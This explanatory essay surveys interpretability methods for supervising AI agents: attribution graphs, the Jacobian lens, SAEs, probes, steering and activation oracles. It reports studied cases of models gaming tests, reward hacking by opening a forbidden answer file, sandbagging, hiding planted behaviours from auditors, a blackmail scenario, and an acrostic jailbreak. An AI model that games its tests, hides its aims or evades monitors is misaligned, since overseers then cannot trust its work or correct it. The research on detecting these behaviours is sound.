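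A model's "I don't know" can be misleading. In August 2025 Anthropic described a small experiment, which it asked readers to treat as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku, told to act as a preschool student, said it didn't know the square root of 27, though it normally answers correctly. In the graph, features for preschool children strengthened the "I don't know" response. Amplifying one of these features threefold in an ordinary conversation made Claude claim to be five years old. People who rely on an assistant to report its limits would want to know whether such an answer comes from missing knowledge or from the role it is playing.

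### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does. The researchers describe their published cases as existence proofs and as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect.

One reason the method fails is that it holds attention fixed. A graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. In the cosine case, the researchers couldn't explain why Claude drew on the user's suggestion at all.

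Graphs also omit inactive features. In one test, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked Claude how to make one. Claude spelled out the word, began to answer, and refused only in the next sentence. The graph showed that Claude had produced the letters through separate pathways without representing the whole word beforehand. But no graph could show why Claude didn't refuse once the word was on the page, because the features that should have triggered the refusal were barely active. The researchers had to guess that Claude hadn't connected the word with the request to make something. In support, they found that strongly activating a feature for making bombs at that word could make Claude refuse at once. People who supervise an agent will often want to know why it didn't do something, such as stop and ask.

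Researchers can check circuit tracing against a mechanism they already understand. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues showed how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain neurons promote years later than the one in the sentence and suppress earlier ones. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on this model. It reached 59% token accuracy, which they consider consistent with Anthropic's results.

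Their graph led to relevant features, several of which were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One of these responded to a date in Roman numerals. But the details differed from the known mechanism, in which neurons adjust to the year in the sentence. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another feature contributed only when the first year was between 6 and 14.

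This result validates the method less strongly than the researchers suggest, though they also take it as a hint of differences in how the method breaks a computation down. They chose the features from a graph of one sentence, where a collection of narrow features can imitate a general comparison. They also measured each feature alone, so the comparison may appear only when the features act together. In either case, a reader who had only the graph could have inferred the wrong rule, because more than one set of parts can account for the same behaviour.

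### Reading what a model is disposed to say

A simpler tool can read intermediate steps without a substitute model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool improves on the logit lens, which Lincroft and colleagues used on the Eiffel Tower sentence. The logit lens assumes that every layer stores concepts in the same form as the final layer, which is not true of early layers.

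The new tool, called the Jacobian lens, starts from a question about cause and effect. If one slightly changes an activation h at some layer, how much does the final activation change, at this position and at later ones? For small changes, the answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. The researchers compute it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and take the average:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

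They then multiply an activation by J and apply the final scoring step. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce across many contexts.

The average matters because a concept has different consequences in different sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in each of three prompts. The push also raises "eight" by 0.6 in the first prompt, "silk" by 0.6 in the second and "venom" by 0.6 in the third. On average, "spider" gains 0.4 and each of the other words gains only 0.2. With a thousand such prompts, effects that occur in only one prompt nearly vanish from the average, while the average gain for "spider" stays at 0.4.

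On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped it for "ant". Each word has its own lens vector. They calculated how much of each vector the activation contains, c_spider and c_ant, and exchanged the two amounts:

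h′ = h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider).

Everything in the activation that is perpendicular to both vectors stays as it was. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step questions like this one, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that fits the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This evidence is broader than the Dallas case and includes the failures, which may have occurred because the model reached the answer by another route or because the lens vector was a poor match for the concept.

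The researchers also tested for the kind of leak that could explain the Sacramento result. If the vector for "spider" contained some "8", swapping it would work at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. Instead, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network. The researchers also used the lens to study rhyming again. In a couplet that Sonnet 4.5 completed with "coming fight", the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position changed the ending to "morning light". Both results come from Anthropic, but with a different tool and model from the earlier cases.

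### A small part of the activation with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can describe. This component never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in activations, and it might be no more important than any other part.

To check, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which carried roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the lens vectors. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering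 the J-space at later layers.

The model can reuse these representations for different purposes. When the researchers swapped the representation of France for that of China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to three different prompts. Across a wider set of countries, months, animals and number words, however, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

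Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each position gives a rough idea of what the J-space does. Even when the researchers removed them across a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a given text, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, apparently because the written steps held information that the J-space would otherwise hold. The lens may be most useful when the model doesn't write out its steps, which is also when a supervisor who reads only text has the least evidence.

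### A reading is not a complete account of the model's reasoning

A word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task, but the swap affected only some of them.

| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
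|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't depend on the J-space automatic.

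A model can also have information that doesn't appear as a word in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right point, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the length, and changing them changed its answer, from 46 to 65 in one example. The same change did not affect where the model broke its lines.

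The second result is more troubling for supervision. The researchers do not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the J-space, and they warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass it, as line-breaking does. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

### Does Claude have a global workspace?

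The study takes its title from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts the brain activity that adjusts your posture, which you don't notice, with a plan to go shopping, which you can describe and reason about. According to the theory, you can describe and reason about information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

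The J-space resembles this in that the model can report what is in it, many later parts of the network read from it, and it holds only a few unrelated things at a time. In one test, it held only about six words from a list of unrelated words at once.

Some of the resemblance follows from the method. The researchers chose the lens vectors because they lead to particular words, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. The method did not guarantee that the same vectors would also carry intermediate steps in reasoning, and the experiments with split vectors are the best evidence that they do. But a workspace in the brain sends information back through recurrent loops to the processes that supplied it, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The study also found no clearly separate processors competing for entry to the workspace.

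According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. Anthropic invited them to respond to the study, which they did in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Their questions also led the researchers to change parts of the study while it was still in progress. This probably improved the study, but it was not an independent replication.

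The interventions cannot settle whether Claude is conscious, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which compares the lens with older tools and reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. A programmer can use the lens without answering that question, because supervision depends on whether changing a representation changes what the model does.

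### Asking about one decision

Suppose a coding agent rewrote a failing test and explained that the test was out of date. To check whether that was the reason, the programmer could read the model's internal representations just before the edit. The reading might include a word such as "outdated" or "cheat", and either would suggest a possible reason to test. The programmer could then remove that representation, rerun the step, and see whether the agent still rewrites the test. If it doesn't, the representation mattered to this decision.

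If the agent still rewrites the test, the representation may have played no part, or a second reason may have been enough on its own, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Even a clear positive result applies to only one edit in one file. To find out how often the agent edits tests for that reason, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on many edits, including ones that looked innocent.

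Sometimes a case leads to a wider pattern. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in academic citations. The model used it to work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model gave 1998 instead. Studying sums alone would not have revealed this use. The 
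result shows that the mechanism isn't limited to one prompt, but not how much of the model's arithmetic works this way.

Tracing how a model reaches an answer is slow. An attribution graph explains one token, and when the method works, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture. Tracing every token of a 300-token explanation would take 300 to 600 hours, so the researcher has to choose a few based on where they already suspect a problem. Lindsey and colleagues think their methods could catch some hidden problems by luck, but they would treat finding nothing as only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

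## Experiments that compare these methods with simpler ones

One extra sentence in the prompt may help a programmer at least as much as an hour of tracing or a carefully built steering vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent rewrites failing tests in 20% of its tasks and that a steering vector reduces this to 8%. If the instruction "Do not edit the tests" reduces it to 5%, the programmer has no use for the vector. An experiment that compared the vector only with the unmodified agent would not show this.

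Experiments usually compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. For detection, the simpler methods include searching for keywords, asking another language model to read the text, and fitting a linear probe. The probe also reads activations, so some experiments compare two internal methods, such as an SAE, which takes a lot of computing to train, and a probe, which needs almost none.

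### Mentioning baseball in a poem

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. It took its concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, so an SAE should have had a feature for each one. In the detection task, a method scores texts with and without the concept. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

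In the steering task, a method has to work the concept into the model's answer to an unrelated instruction, for example by bringing baseball into a poem. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero for any of the three gets 0. A vector that makes the model write "baseball" over and over therefore scores 0. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

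| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

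(LoRA trains small added matrices, as the LoRRA method of Zou and colleagues does, but on examples of text instead of target activations.)

Prompting won the steering task by a wide margin, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while difference in means stayed at about 0.24 on both. Two models from one family can't establish a trend, but the result qualifies the finding that newer and larger models are more steerable. More capable models may respond better to steering vectors, but even better to prompts.

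ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same study, also adds a single direction to the activations, and it came close to LoRA. Using a vector therefore doesn't in itself explain the weaker results of difference in means. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1's direction to produce the wanted text, whereas difference in means only describes how two sets of activations differ.

The detection scores are less impressive given the last row, where a detector that only counts words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914. Most of these concepts must therefore have been easy to recognise from vocabulary, and on such texts an internal detector can add very little. A supervisor would care more about texts whose wording doesn't reveal the concept, which AxBench did not set out to collect.

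The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers picked the feature. The detection score was 0.695 when they chose it by its published label and 0.917 when they used labelled examples, so much of the SAE's poor detection came from the feature labels. Choosing the feature with labelled examples did not improve steering.

### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

The linear probe is among the best methods in the table at detection and the worst at steering. This is partly because a model's activations contain information that the model doesn't use. There is also a more mechanical reason, which can be seen even in a model that represents each token with two numbers.

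Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is the concept plus some background fluctuation, and the second is the same fluctuation alone. The best probe for the concept subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the fluctuation, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes the activation by (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction also pushes the second number down, and the model's later layers respond to a fluctuation that never happened. With enough examples, the difference in means is (1, 0), because the fluctuation averages out.

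*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites brain-imaging work which argues that the direction a linear detector uses to find a concept is not necessarily the direction that represents it. The paper applies this to SAEs, where the encoder detects features and the decoder writes them, so it treats the decoder's directions as the ones that represent concepts. Developers may therefore need different vectors to detect a problem and to correct it.

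### A partial rebuttal from Denmark

Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, suspected that AxBench had judged SAEs by bad labels. They replaced the usual machine-written labels with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, attach to their own posts. A post about a pitcher might carry the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 forums, from cooking to law, and measured the share of tokens in each post on which each SAE feature was active. A feature matched a tag well if it was active often in posts with the tag and rarely in posts without it. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

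Steering with these features worked far better than AxBench had reported. On several forums it matched the LoRA score from the earlier study, though it remained below prompting. When the judge rated only whether the concept was present, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed. Repeating the original setup with 100 random features and their published labels gave roughly the original poor result, so a difference in how the benchmark was run is unlikely to explain the improvement.

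Steering got only modestly worse without the filter for features likely to affect the output, so features chosen purely because they track a topic also tended to produce that topic in the output. The method also worked at an earlier layer that had not been used during development.

Still, the rebuttal addresses a different question from AxBench. AxBench started with a concept and tested whether an SAE could supply a feature for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the SAE and looked for the features that best matched some tag. Someone who wants to correct a particular tendency in an agent also starts with a concept, and can't switch to whichever tendency has the cleanest feature.

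The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the old labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than a machine-written description. LoRA might have improved on the tags too, but its score comes from the old concepts. The researchers also picked a separate steering strength for each feature from 20 candidates, generating 20 answers with each candidate, or 400 per feature. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, which does not match Wu and colleagues' own account.

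They also object to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which gave no points for the concept to several answers that were close to the topic or directly on it. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but the trial found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

Jørgensen and Hansen add that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This is a reasonable point about what SAEs reveal, but why prompting is better hardly matters to someone who has to choose a method. An instruction can be expected to get a poem to mention baseball. Steering has a stronger claim where an instruction can't be expected to work, for instance because the model conceals the behaviour or can't control it in response to a prompt.

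### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a safety task that companies face, recognising harmful intent in users' requests. The data included jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and the team reserved new kinds of jailbreak for the final test. Performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks matters most because people will keep inventing disguises that no training set contains.

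An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation. The SAE-based probe instead gives weights to a handful of SAE features:

s = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₖfₖ.

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. The researchers hoped instead that these features would help probes generalize to new data. If harmful requests in the training data happen to be longer than harmless ones, an ordinary probe can learn to detect length. A probe that may use only a few meaningful features is less able to learn such accidental patterns, so it might work better on new jailbreaks.

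Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE-based probe did well on requests like those in its training data but distinctly worse on new kinds. The team concluded that linear probes take little compute and work very well, and it made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

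*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in conditions that ought to favour them, including scarce training data, very few positive examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In each condition, the SAE-based probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe, though they did better on some individual datasets. Adding them to a set of simpler probes and combining the results gave no consistent gain over the simpler probes alone.

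*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called these results "substantially more negative" than the ones the same researchers had posted a few months earlier. It also warned that an SAE's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness. Developers of new SAEs have mainly reported progress on reconstruction, but an SAE can improve by that measure without getting better at any task.

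One reader commented under the post that the researchers had used the same layer for every task. A concept might be represented by a few clean features at one layer and spread across many at another, and a badly chosen layer harms a probe restricted to a few features more than an unrestricted one. The reader also considered the results "not very important" for anyone who uses SAEs only to discover features.

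The best argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody has named yet, which a probe cannot do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* at first found SAEs promising for identifying accidental correlations and badly made datasets, but then achieved similar results without them. An SAE's advantage in discovery therefore has to be shown in each case, by comparing its results with what a person could have found by reading the data.

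### When a vector pushes the wrong way

Anyone relying on steering would want to know how often it does harm, which an average score doesn't show. Suppose a vector makes an honest answer 20 percentage points more likely on 70 of 100 prompts and 20 points less likely on the other 30. The average gain of 8 points makes the vector look weak but helpful, even though it does harm on nearly a third of the prompts.

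*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, a 2024 study, tested how well vectors transfer to new prompts and measured their effects on single inputs. The effects varied widely between inputs for the same concept. For some concepts, the vector shifted the model's behavior in the opposite direction to the intended one on a sizeable share of inputs.

For a small push, the change in the score y of some answer is approximately

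change in y ≈ α × (∇y(h) · v),

where ∇y(h) is the gradient of y at h. The vector v is the same for every input, but the gradient depends on h, so the product can be positive for one prompt and negative for another. Suppose that a researcher finds an honesty vector from multiple-choice questions and that the honest answer is usually option A. The vector then contains some preference for the letter A. On a question where the honest answer is B, the honesty part and the letter part work against each other, and the letter part may win. The 2024 study found that, for some concepts, accidental biases in the data explained a substantial part of the differences between inputs.

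Steering also does some damage when it works. In AxBench, stronger steering got more of the concept into the answer but lowered the score for following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it less useful in production for that reason. The benchmark measures only part of the damage, because a fluent, on-topic reply would get the same score even if it contained a wrong sum or code that doesn't run. Measuring any loss of general ability requires testing the model before and after steering on the work it is supposed to do.

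Several corrections at once make this harder. AxBench steers towards one concept at a time, but a developer might want an agent to be more honest, less sycophantic, more cautious with files and readier to ask questions. If each of the k vectors moves the activation by a distance α, and the product of any two of them (scaled to length one) is r, then together they move it by

α × √(k + k(k − 1)r).

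If four vectors each move the activation by a quarter of its length and are perpendicular (r = 0), the total push is half the activation's length, about as hard as the one in a main experiment on emotion vectors in Claude. If r is 0.3, the push is 69% of the activation's length. Traits that people regard as good probably overlap to some extent, so the total may exceed what a developer would infer from testing each vector alone. When vectors partly oppose each other, one correction undoes some of another. The formula covers only the size of the push, and the effect on behaviour could be better or worse than would be expected from its size.

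### Two features for green

If researchers could predict which features will affect a model's output, they would waste less time on the others. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner examined this in a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026. They asked a model for the color of grass and found two features that looked almost identical, since both were active on green things and promoted tokens related to green. When they inhibited one of them, the model answered "Red", but inhibiting the other changed nothing.

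The feature that mattered feeds into later features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other feeds into features for the six-character codes that web pages use for colors. The researchers therefore tested the model by asking for the code for green. This time, inhibiting the web-code feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. The researchers scored the position of the right feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ordering would average 0.5.

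| What Opus 4.7 could see about each feature | Average position |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first row matters because features are usually labelled from the texts that activate them, and here those texts were hardly better than chance for identifying which feature would steer. The task was hard by design, since each group consisted of features that descriptions based on such texts fail to separate. Even with all the information, the right feature would on average rank between second and third among five candidates. Ten groups is also a very small sample.

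The same note contains a case closer to safety work. Among several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it, and only that one changed what Claude Haiku 4.5 did in a test scenario about blackmail. An auditor who had picked another "desperation" feature by its label would have monitored one that didn't affect the model's behavior in that test. This only partly agrees with Jørgensen and Hansen's results. Their features did tend to cause what they tracked, but they had picked the 50 best matches out of a very large number.

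### Neurons as ready-made tools

SAEs, probes and steering vectors all need training or examples. In the second part of their 2026 work on neurons for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap tried a method that needs neither. Each neuron already acts as a small steering vector, so they only had to choose neurons for a concept, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They judged candidates by the texts that most activate each neuron, automated descriptions of it, and the Jacobian lens.

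The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods. These results make neurons a sensible first choice for someone who needs a detector the same day and has no labels. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples would still do better to train a classifier.

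The steering result is more surprising, given how poorly label-based SAE features did in AxBench. One plausible reason is that Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. The same kind of information improved predictions in Anthropic's note on the color green. However, performing about as well as trained methods is a modest result if those methods do noticeably worse than a prompt.

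Their study also tested "unlearning" methods, which some developers use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Those developers then check that the model's accuracy on questions about the subject has dropped. This simpler test would have been misleading, because Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Examining neurons helped them show how.

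### Choosing a method for a day-long task

These experiments support a fairly conventional approach for a programmer who leaves an agent alone for the day. To change the agent's behaviour, the programmer would try a prompt first, then fine-tuning if the prompt fails, and would use steering only for tendencies that neither can change or for experiments about causes. To detect a behaviour the programmer already has examples of, other methods rarely do better than a simple probe.

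The probe's main advantage over a language model that reads the transcript is that it needs less compute. The agent computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token. A research digest, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), reports that probes have become robust enough against jailbreaks for production use, with orders of magnitude less compute than language-model classifiers. A probe can therefore monitor every step of a long task, while a language model might have to check only a sample.

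A detector that is good enough for single requests may still be useless over a whole day. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps, the agent takes 500 steps a day, and errors at different steps are independent. On an entirely innocent day, the probe will raise about five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. To reduce that chance to 10%, the probe could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 4,700 innocent steps. The probability score in AxBench averages over lenient and strict thresholds, so it is a poor guide to whether a detector can meet that standard.

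Early work on agents includes Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time. For a supervisor, the most important test would compare such probes with a language model reading the same transcripts, and count separately the cases in which the text looks innocent. If a probe catches none of those cases, its only advantage is that it costs less to run.

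Goodfire has since used probes to change how a model learns. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reports for TIME that the company gave models mathematics puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Under standard training, which rewarded correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that penalising them through a probe sharply reduced the cheating, in models about 1/300 the size of the most advanced systems. A log of opened files would also expose this cheating, so the technique would be more useful against shortcuts that leave no such record.

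All of these uses call for some caution, because internal readings can fail once a model is optimised against them, and steering can weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them.

There is least evidence about correction over long tasks. AxBench and its Danish successor test single replies, mostly a few paragraphs long, from models that Google released in 2024. An agent that works for a day produces tens of thousands of tokens, and a steering vector acts on every one. A small loss of accuracy at each step could add up, or the agent might notice and repair its own mistakes. To find out, researchers could have one agent repair the same set of programs under three conditions: with an instruction not to tamper with the tests, with fine-tuning against tampering, and with a steering vector. They could then count the tampered tests and the working programs.

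## Tests with a known answer: planted behaviours and injected concepts

Researchers can count the tests a coding agent has tampered with by comparing its files before and after, but they have no similar record of an ordinary model's hidden aims to check a method's findings against. To create a known answer, they train a model to have a particular flaw, or put a particular concept into its activations, and then test whether other people, other programs or the model itself can report it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

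### An auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which teams of people look for a planted flaw without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the game. Marks and colleagues trained a reward-hacking objective into a language model with synthetic documents, which describe a behaviour instead of demonstrating it, and then trained the model to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams found it.

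The game shows that people can uncover an aim that a model conceals. It doesn't show which of their methods work best, because it had only four teams and one model, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Some of the project's techniques don't need access to activations. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

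*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game in which one team investigated ten model organisms for sandbagging, which is deliberately poor performance on tests of ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access, which lets investigators use a model but not look inside it, was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. SAEs and probes looked more promising, but researchers explored them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have won the game.

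### Fifty-six models that rarely confess

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. Their test set, AuditBench, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter the user, and some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. Others respond to impossible programming problems by writing in the results the tests expect and presenting this as a complete solution.

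Each behaviour comes in four versions, made by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. The researchers planted it with either example conversations or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. To teach the model to hide it, they then trained the model on conversations with its confessions edited out. A stricter procedure, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

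The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them. Each success rate in the table is based on 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
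| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results. None of the three best conditions uses activations.

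The five internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. They did best on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On targets trained with conversations they made almost no difference, and after KTO they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. In AuditBench, then, internal tools helped least with the models that hid their behaviour best, which is a problem if the main reason to look inside a model is that it may hide something. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and undergone KTO, no tool of any kind, including text-based ones, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

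Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The vector may have made the models more likely to report faults without making those reports more accurate.

### Clues that the agent couldn't use

Some tools produced relevant evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, in the models that hard-code expected test results, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed fairly directly at the behaviour. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find it.

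The agent did better with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. In one version, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With an SAE that showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two text-based tools. Comparing the SAE only with ordinary chat would have made the SAE look much more valuable than it was.

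Agents also left good tools unused. In two thirds of the runs where they could use text completion without a helper, they never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Until then, a developer can't assume that a tool that finds good evidence will also lead an investigator to the right conclusion.

### Asking a second model about the activations

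An SAE returns a list of features that someone has to interpret. With an activation oracle, an investigator can ask a question in ordinary language, such as what secret word a model is hiding. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues train these oracles by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study (*Activation Oracles*, 2025).

They first run the target model on a prompt and save one or more activations. Then they give the oracle a question preceded by placeholder tokens, one for each saved activation. Early in the oracle's own computation, they add each saved activation v to the oracle's activation h at the corresponding placeholder:

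h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a comparable effect. The oracle then writes an answer. It learns to do this from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the target's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

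In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier internal method did so only 4% of the time. In another test, the target followed encoded instructions in its prompt, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three tests of this kind. It had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

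Good answers from an oracle can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. A language model could then do the same job by reading the transcript, without the activations. The secret-word test mostly avoids this problem because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. A supervisor who asked whether an agent intended to deceive would not have this safeguard, since much of the oracle's answer might come from what the agent had written.

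### Asking the model itself

A model might also report on its own activations. Conversation can't establish this, because models are trained on many descriptions of people examining their thoughts and can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first reported in 2025), Lindsey therefore injected known concepts into models' activations and checked whether the models reported them.

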